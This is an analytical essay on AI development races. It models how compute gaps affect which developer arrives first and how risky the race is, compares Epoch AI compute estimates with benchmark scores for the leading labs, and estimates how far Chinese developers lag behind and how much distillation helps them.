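The arrival formula can be applied to developers with unequal compute, although Gan does not model them. A developer with half its rival's compute progresses exactly as if it had equal compute but put half as large a share into research. The table below applies the formula to Gan's illustrative calibration, which is a scenario rather than an estimate. The resulting figures are not Gan's. They assume that both developers put half of their compute into research and that the smaller one cannot copy the larger. The delay and the odds also assume that both developers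 begin the period together.

| Smaller developer's compute | Arrives later by | Odds of winning the prize, larger to smaller | Head start the smaller one needs for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times less | 2.3 months | 54:46 | 9.2 months |
| 2 times less | 4.1 months | 58:42 | 24.5 months |
| 10 times less | 15.1 months | 76:24 | no head start is enough |

The delays are short relative to the gaps in compute. A developer with half its rival's compute has as much today as the rival had six months ago, so it can finish at most six months behind. Its delay is 4.1 months when speed rises with the square root of compute, and would be 5.4 months if speed were proportional to compute. If compute weren't growing, the square-root rule would give a delay of 7.5 months.

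Growth in compute also makes a head start less useful. In the research race with a fixed amount of work and constant speeds, a developer with half its rival's compute would need to start 7.5 months early to tie. When compute grows, it needs to start 24.5 months early, because it has very little compute in the early months. A developer with less than about 42% of its rival's compute cannot tie however early it starts. A lead shrinks even between equal developers, so one that begins the period three months late finishes only 1.1 months late. Better AI raises research productivity in this model, but it does not make the lead grow, because both developers benefit once they reach the same stage.

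The odds are the least certain part of the table because Gan did not measure the strength of the contest. If each month of head start had twice the effect on the odds, they would be 65:35 with half the compute and 91:9 with a tenth.

The smaller developer could also put more of its compute into research. With two-thirds of its rival's compute, it could match the rival's speed by raising its research share from 50% to 75%. With half the compute, it could cut its delay to 0.3 months by serving no customers. With a tenth, it would arrive 10.5 months late even then. Developers in Gan's model would give up their customers, because serving them adds nothing to their payoffs, but a real developer needs the revenue.

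If all the developers keep their research share at 50%, unequal compute makes the industry slightly safer. Suppose one of the three has half as much compute as each of the others. It reaches each level of capability later, when safety research has made more progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 72%. If it has a tenth as much, the chance falls to about 67%. This result assumes that safety learning does not depend on total compute, so a small developer learns as much about safety each month as a large one.

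A gap between developers also slightly weakens the incentive to race. In Gan's payoff formula, when all three developers are level, the contest adds 2.5% to a developer's expected payoff for each month that developer saves. When one is a year ahead, the contest adds 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each of the others. The leader gains less because it already has part of the advantage that speed could bring, and the followers gain less because they are less likely to win. Harris and Vickers found a stronger effect in their model of research races, in which both sides worked harder as the gap narrowed.

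All of these figures would change if the smaller developer could copy the larger one. If every developer published its findings immediately, as in an ideal form of open source, all of them would work from the same frontier and arrive together, however unequal their compute. Gan finds that they would then slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. If they published after a delay, they would keep a head start as long as the delay and part of the reason to race.

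### More rivals and more resources

A developer's speed also depends on how many rivals it has. In Gan's model, two developers would put 11% of their compute into research and take 27.7 months. Four would put in 95%, the maximum, and take 14.6 months. Developers put more into research when they have more rivals because there are more competitors to take the prize from and each developer causes a smaller part of the total danger. These figures assume that adding developers at a given research share doesn't change the total danger. If each new developer adds its own danger, developers may put less into research, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

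Gan gives every new developer its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting a fixed pool among more firms also moves resources towards speed. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in their model may keep racing even when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

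In this model, more resources always bring AGI sooner but do not always make it more dangerous. If there are few enough firms that each still expects to gain from AGI, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms put some of them into safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. This result bears on proposals to limit chips, but it concerns resources that all firms receive, so it does not establish what happens when only one developer gets more chips.

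The models also differ on what happens if one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can credibly commit to more safety, this leads its rivals to slow down too. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three equal developers, a small slowdown by one leads the other two to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer otherwise has at stake, and to speed up if it is worth less.

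Even when rivals slow down, the effect may be limited. In Gan's main scenario, if one developer cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Each developer in Gan's model chooses one share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down and then speed up again if the others do not follow.

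### Stopping when a rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm respond once it learns that its rival has stopped. Their two firms are identical and advance at the same speed until they stop for good. A more advanced technology earns more but brings a higher risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Only progress at the frontier creates risk, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

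If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. In one example, where the firms compete on output and better technology lowers their costs, the frontier stops between 0.51 and 0.59 units of time after the start. A firm would stop at 0.51 if its rival had never begun, so competition adds at most about 15% to how far the technology goes.

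When news arrives slowly, a firm that stops may watch its rival race ahead for a long time. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which both firms discount profits at 10% a year and racing carries a hazard of 1 a year, meaning a disaster takes one year on average. If the firms trust each other to be rational, racing forever is a possible outcome only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Slow news alone is therefore a weak explanation for a race this dangerous.

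Distrust matters much more. Even if each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, the firms could still avoid disaster in two ways. They could both stop on an agreed date without waiting to see what the other does, or one could stop first and rely on the other to follow. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it less risky to stop first. But it also tempts a firm to break an agreement on a shared date, because the firm can keep racing briefly until it confirms that its rival has stopped.

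More transparency can therefore make stopping harder before it makes it easier. In the same example, if news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, the firms can both stop on a shared date, although they may also race forever. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, so they always race. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile whenever a rational rival seems likely to hold out.

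In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let one firm start ahead and both firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at less than the firms' top speed, and disaster is a risk whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that research has made safe. Both firms have the same top speed, so the follower can catch up only if the leader slows down.

The leader may choose to let the follower catch up. In one example, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. The leader starts with a capability of 0.20, exactly at the limit of what is safe, and the follower starts at 0.10. The leader slows to the pace of safety research while the follower works at full speed. The follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, and both then keep to the safe pace. The leader gives up its lead because it expects the follower to show restraint too once they are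 level.

If the follower would keep racing after it caught up, the leader would do better to race from the start, with a payoff of 0.345 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.340 if it slows down first and speeds up later. Both patterns are equilibria at this intermediate level of risk. Permanent restraint by both firms stops being an equilibrium of this kind when the risk is low enough, and racing from every position stops being one when the risk is high enough. A leader already far beyond the safe limit may still race, because if it waited it would lose its lead and still be exposed to disaster for a long time.

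A leader that stays within the safe limit would lose less if the follower had a lower top speed. If the follower could reach only 0.7 of the leader's top speed, it would need 0.5 units of time to close the same gap instead of 0.2, so the leader would keep its extra profits for longer. A follower with a higher top speed would increase the leader's loss, because it could catch up sooner and then overtake the leader.

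## Do the developers with the most compute lead?

Developers with more compute have tended to have better models, but the correlation is loose. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had the most compute and had the highest-scoring model. Google DeepMind was second on both counts and Anthropic was third. Meta was the clearest exception, with nearly as much compute as Anthropic but a far weaker model. Six months later, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model, although OpenAI probably still had much more compute.

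### How much compute each developer uses

To estimate each developer's compute, Epoch AI (2026) gives every uncertain quantity, such as power capacity or spending, a range and repeats the calculation many times with different values from those ranges. The median result is its central estimate, and 90% of the results fall within the interval it reports. The estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents (H100e), are:

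| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because the developer mostly uses SpaceX's own data centres, and SpaceX has published details of the chips in them. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute from the 1.9 GW of capacity that OpenAI disclosed, assuming that OpenAI rented Nvidia's chips in roughly the proportions in which Nvidia sold them. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e.

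The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is the 1.4 GW figure in OpenAI's memo. About half of that capacity probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest. One check on this figure is Epoch AI's estimate that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e.

Google and Meta own many chips, but outsiders don't know how many their AI laboratories use. Google had perhaps the equivalent of 3.4 million H100 chips running, about half of them for its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total. Meta had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips running and may have used half of them to recommend posts and advertisements.

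OpenAI's first place is therefore uncertain. If the errors are independent, the intervals imply only about a 60% chance that it had more compute than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more than Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic may be wider than the table shows, because the estimates include the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models but probably not the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's. Counting Microsoft's chips could add up to a quarter to OpenAI's total.

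### How the ECI scores models

Epoch AI compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, addresses this problem by linking easy and hard benchmarks through models tested on both.

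Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and each model has a capability. The index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

and finds the values that best fit all the results together. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 155 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The benchmark separates the first two models well, but it could hardly tell the third from an even better one.

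Epoch AI sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress.

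For a recent leading model, the 90% interval usually extends two or three points on either side of the score. Scores also shift as new results arrive. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but by September the scores were 162.5 and 161.7. In November Epoch AI switched to a statistical method that gives better-justified intervals. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the new method. Scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

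The intervals do not capture every kind of error. Developers can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates their scores. Fable 5's safeguards also blocked some requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers could count a blocked task as a failure or let an older Claude model answer it. When Artificial Analysis ran its own index, the older model took over on about 8% of tasks.

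Other data give a fairly similar ranking. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler statistical model of the same type to a different collection of benchmark results, and its ranking of 74 AI models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ECI's. However, both rankings rely on tests, which differ from jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the two models at the top of the ECI in November 2026 fell short of Epoch's standard for employees when it tried them on its own work.

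### Compute and scores side by side

The table shows each developer's best model on the ECI at two dates, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Best model by the end of 2025 | Score | Best model by the end of August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
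| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | 146.9 | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |

At the end of 2025, developers ranked in the same order by score as by compute, except that Meta and SpaceXAI swapped places. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were too close to rank with confidence on either measure. Anthropic's best model scored five points lower than OpenAI's, and their intervals did not overlap.

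The sizes of the gaps match differences in compute less well. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute and was 8 points behind. Meta had 1.6 times as much compute as SpaceXAI but was 14 points behind it.

A developer's compute in December is also a poor guide to how much it had when it trained the models it was then selling. All five developers' compute at least tripled during 2025, so most of the chips arrived too late for much of that training. At the end of 2024, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had almost equal compute, and in 2025 they produced almost equally capable models. Grok 4 scored 146.9 in July, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the same in September. By the end of the year, Anthropic had nearly twice as much compute as SpaceXAI, and in July 2026 its best model scored almost nine points higher than SpaceXAI's. This is what we would expect if more compute leads to better models after a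 delay, though the two companies also changed in other ways.

From September 2024 to August 2026, 13 models set a record on the ECI. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one, so the three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 set every record. Below the top score, smaller developers can keep up with larger ones. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot scored 157.3 with Kimi K3, slightly above the best models that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had released by the end of August.

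### Did Anthropic catch up in compute first?

Anthropic took first place in June 2026, probably well before it caught up with OpenAI in compute. Epoch AI has not formally forecast either company's compute for the end of 2026, but it has traced some of what they added during the year. In the first half, Anthropic gained about 200,000 H100e at the Indiana campus and another 280,000 by renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. These additions raise the December estimate to about 1.7 million H100e, excluding Anthropic's share of the newer Colossus 2 and any growth elsewhere. If OpenAI's stock tripled over the year at a steady rate, in line with its planned spending, it had about 3 million H100e by mid-year.

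Colossus 1 can't have contributed much to Fable 5. Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May, a month after it announced Claude Mythos, a model of the same class.

The two companies' spending then converged. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and nearly $10 billion in the third. OpenAI's plan for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was about 80% of that average, up from 42% of OpenAI's spending in 2025. Anthropic may be paying a high price for the Colossus chips, so the gap in compute may have narrowed less than the gap in spending. Some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

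Growth rates over several years suggest a slower convergence. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, Anthropic would need three years to catch up from 42% of OpenAI's spending. OpenAI estimates that Anthropic had 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI, so if capacity grew at the same rates, Anthropic would need about one year to catch up.

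Anthropic had less compute partly by choice. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February 2026 that the company was spending somewhat less than some rivals. In April, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 GW of computing capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

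By November, the two companies were tied at the top of the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it. Both scores are about six points above the trend Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June, although the new method may account for part of the difference.

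### What developers use their compute for

Only the compute that a developer uses for research directly improves its next model. OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and customers in 2025, which left about 900,000 H100 equivalents for research at the end of the year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training, but it would have needed to use about three-quarters of its chips for research to match OpenAI's research compute.

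Google DeepMind may have had more research compute than either. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on shared activities that are mainly AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, including about $8 billion on compute. DeepMind gets more computation for its money because it uses Google's own chips and does not pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's research compute at roughly 1 million H100e, but considers the evidence weak. If the estimate is right, the developer with the most research compute had the second-best model at the end of 2025.

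A developer with more research compute may not do a larger final training run, since most research compute goes to experiments, as Denain and Wu found for OpenAI in 2024. Some may also go to models that developers never release. Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2024. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released, and used 32,000 of these chips.

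Using more compute to answer questions can also raise a developer's score. OpenAI's Pro models use more compute per answer, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored three points higher than the standard GPT-5.5. Fable 5 led the standard version by nearly four points but led Pro by less than one. A developer with spare chips can more easily offer a model like Pro to many customers.

A chip shortage may disrupt a developer's service before it affects its models' scores. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic and at least three times when its attempts to save compute worsened the performance of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's models were close to the best at the time, so its reduced capacity to serve customers did not mean that its research was progressing more slowly.

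### Methods, staff and management

A better training method can raise a model's score faster than new chips can. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 less than four weeks later. R1 is V3 with extra training to reason at length before it answers. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. This 6.6-point gain is more than the best non-reasoning models gained in a typical year.

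Meta was slow to adopt this method, which explains part of its low score. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, did not reason at length. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released the same month, did not either, but it scored 137.5, more than four points higher. Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and frequent leadership changes at Meta.

In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work, hired heavily, and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of Scale AI, a data company. Its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 in April 2026, almost 20 points more than Maverick. Meta's AI compute had also roughly quadrupled during 2025, so the improvement cannot be credited to new management alone. In May, Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to expect a leading model from Meta. Meta's gap to the best score narrowed from 22 points at the end of 2025 to seven by August 2026.

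SpaceXAI also lost key staff, and Second Thoughts argues that it gave up Colossus 1 because it could not use the site. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, so it had not run short of chips. Its best model in August was six points behind Anthropic's.

Second Thoughts called Google the most surprising failure and suggested that its many established products had held it back. That judgement was soon outdated, as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Artificial Analysis index in the autumn until Fable 5.2 passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google DeepMind credited the above-trend score of another model in the family, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and to investment in its organisation, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This explanation suggests that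 compute helps, but it comes from the developer itself and doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of the investment.

### What five companies can show

A match between compute and scores as close as the one at the end of 2025 would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those rankings match a given order exactly or with one neighbouring pair swapped.

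However, the result depends on how the companies are ranked by compute. In early 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* put Google first, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It gave more weight to chips that companies owned or planned to buy, while Epoch AI estimates the compute they were using. The correlation between compute rank and ECI scores at the end of 2025 is 0.9 with Epoch AI's ranking and −0.1 with FutureSearch's, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). Compute in use is the better measure of a developer's production rate, but with only five companies, a few changes in rank can eliminate the correlation.

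FutureSearch also predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026 despite being last in compute, because it had the strongest staff and the most success in automating its own research. Anthropic was tied for the lead in November. By then it had acquired much more compute, so its success doesn't show that staff and automation can make up for a lasting shortage of chips.

A good model can also bring in the money to buy more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the start of 2026 to $30 billion three months later, which helped it pay for more chips. Developers with better models may therefore have more compute, even if compute had little to do with their earlier success.

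Differences among the leading developers may also be too small to measure this way. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. In the scenario based on Gan's model, a developer with that advantage finishes 2.3 months earlier. At the recent pace of progress, models gain about 2.7 points on the ECI in that time, which is roughly the margin of error on one model's score. Meta's weak models in 2025 show that a large stock of chips does not guarantee a leading model. But measuring how much extra compute helps requires comparing developers whose stocks differ by much more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

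## How many months of lead does more compute buy?

A developer with twice its rival's compute can expect to lead by about three months if the rival cannot copy its models, and by perhaps half that if it can. These rough figures come from comparing US and Chinese developers, whose compute gap is large enough to show clearly in test scores. They imply a lead of one to two months for a gap as small as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

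### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Every model to top the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The data cover models released through December 2025, and the lag seems to have changed little since.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. US developers had passed that score 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier, between the releases of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Trend lines through each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. In November, Epoch AI put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

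The gap looks smaller on other measures. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems and which scaling01 treats as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 ranked third on that index in July but ninth by September, after US developers released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, but a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

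All these lags are measured between public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the US lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models privately for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos six weeks before the company announced it. But a security researcher quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that China has unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

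Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. Evidence about how far open-weight models lag therefore overlaps with evidence about Chinese models. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by a roughly constant lag, and Mozilla put it at three to six months in September. The lag depends partly on which developers choose to publish. Meta has been backing away from open weights, and if the strongest open developers did the same, the lag would grow even if no one's research slowed down.

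### From sixteen times the compute to 13 months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how far behind a shortage of chips should leave Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts with the compute available to the top developers in each country, including what Chinese developers rent abroad. The US developers have about 16 times as much. Based on past gains in capabilities from compute, that advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lead close to the observed one.

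If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, the estimate gives a general rule:

lead in months = 13 × log(compute ratio) / log(16)

A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation correspond to two doublings, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese developers four times as many chips.

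Under this rule, a lead stays the same length as long as the compute ratio does. A developer has to keep buying chips as fast as its rival to keep its lead, and faster to lengthen it. This is consistent with Epoch AI's tentative view that the capability gap between the two countries has stayed about the same because the compute gap has.

The rule also implies that a year of progress at the frontier is worth about a 13-fold increase in compute. The leading developers' stocks of chips roughly tripled or quadrupled in 2025, so better methods and data would have to supply the remaining factor of three or four. The 13-month lag therefore applies to a developer that is short of chips but knows the same methods as the leader. A developer that had to discover every method itself would be further behind.

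Chinese developers would also be further behind if they had only Chinese chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, and under the rule a ratio of 50 gives a lead of 18 months. Access to foreign chips may therefore shorten the US lead by about five months, almost as much as IFP's figure for distillation. Chinese developers buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. The comparison is loose because the ratio of 50 is for yearly production, while the ratio of 16 is for compute in use.

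China's own chip production is unlikely to narrow the gap soon. Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's to fall from about 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even under very generous assumptions about how many chips it can make.

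### Does the rule fit individual models?

One pair of models in Epoch AI's data has almost exactly the ratio that IFP uses. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by a speculative estimate, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10^24, about a sixteenth as much. Kimi K2 Thinking came out three months later and scored five points lower on the ECI, a gap of about four months of progress, so it was about seven months behind. That is close to the average Chinese lag and about half the lag the rule predicts for a developer that cannot copy.

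Another pair, xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1, fits the rule very badly. Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 90 times as much as R1. By the rule it should have been 21 months ahead, but it scored slightly lower, 138.7 to R1's 139.3. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its size.

The rule may work better for a whole industry than for a single model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than an entire ecosystem. A developer that is short of chips can put most of them into one important run and accept fewer experiments and customers. Its best model may then look competitive even though the developer as a whole produces far less. A lead in months then understates the value of extra compute, because it does not count the other models a developer could train with it or the customers it could serve.

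### Ways to catch up without more chips

A developer can get more out of its chips by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. Epoch AI pointed out in its April analysis that these gains narrow the gap only if they help the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both become twice as efficient, a ten-to-one gap remains.

Scarce chips encourage invention. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which makes models cheaper to run, and GRPO, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A developer with small training runs can also try untested methods more freely, because a failed run wastes less compute. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and some methods, such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, save more in larger runs. Google invented the Transformer,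 and most of the other major advances, such as reasoning models, also came from developers with plenty of compute. Epoch AI concludes that invention probably favours the side with more compute.

Richer developers can also attract more researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, adjusted for cost of living. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

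Developers can copy each other's methods quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. One of them, R1, took about a tenth of the computation that Epoch AI guesses o1 took. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

However, a developer that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would advance further in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying they have to pay to find out what works. Leaders can also copy, especially from developers that publish their models and papers. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods come close to making up for a ten-fold gap.

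Followers benefit from falling prices. Leading developers pay a premium for new training data and for the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same products more widely and at far lower prices some months later.

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours the poorer developer, because the leader has no better model to learn from. In one study, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from a much stronger model, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In Epoch AI's comparison, Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers needed several times less compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and more than a hundred times less on MATH, a set of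 competition problems.

The savings vary so much between tests that they are hard to reduce to one number. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the techniques used to train it. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can generally reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a ten-fold gap but not close it.

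Chinese developers have enough data for distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million interactions to three Chinese companies, which used more than 24,000 accounts. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1.

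But a model that learns from another's answers tends to be weaker on whatever the examples did not cover. Smaller models also retain less. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, its 32-billion-parameter distilled version scored 62.1%, and its 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 33.8%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, and greatest for skills that a developer lacks its own training process to teach. A model still needs a lot of its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

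A follower also can't overtake the leader through distillation. ByteDance's founder banned its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make Claude hard to surpass. Another was reportedly to avoid angering the White House.

### Is distillation worth six months?

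The estimates behind IFP's figure of 6.5 months are not independent, although the figure has been repeated widely enough to look like a consensus. 80,000 Hours takes its figure from IFP. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation, and Khan co-wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for IFP with Fist and other colleagues. Epoch AI reached its estimate of a several-fold saving separately, but from the same kind of evidence as IFP, DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1.

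The result also depends heavily on the compute ratio. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts US compute at seven times China's. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve found in October 2025 that the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. These figures cover whole countries, while IFP's ratio compares the top developers and includes rented chips. The table applies the 3.25-month rule to each ratio and subtracts the observed lag, first using the lag between public releases and then adding ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models.

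| Ratio of US to Chinese compute | Lead the rule predicts | Left to explain if the real lag is 6.5 months | Left to explain if it is 8.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 7 | 9.1 months | 2.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 5.3 | 7.8 months | 1.3 months | nothing |

Chips alone explain most or all of the lag if the ratio is 5 to 7, but a ratio of 16 leaves a difference of several months between the predicted and actual lag. For developers at the frontier, IFP's ratio is probably more relevant, because much of a country's compute belongs to companies that do not train leading models. Even then, the months left to explain equal the time all the catch-up routes recover together, minus the time Chinese developers lose for reasons other than a chip shortage. If they do lose time for other reasons, the routes recover more than the table shows.

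There are several other proposed explanations for the missing months. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center think tank, credits Kimi K3 largely to talent, infrastructure and resources, according to ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected*. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, cites talent, distillation and loopholes in the export rules. Talent matters, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in the United States, so this talent helps both countries.

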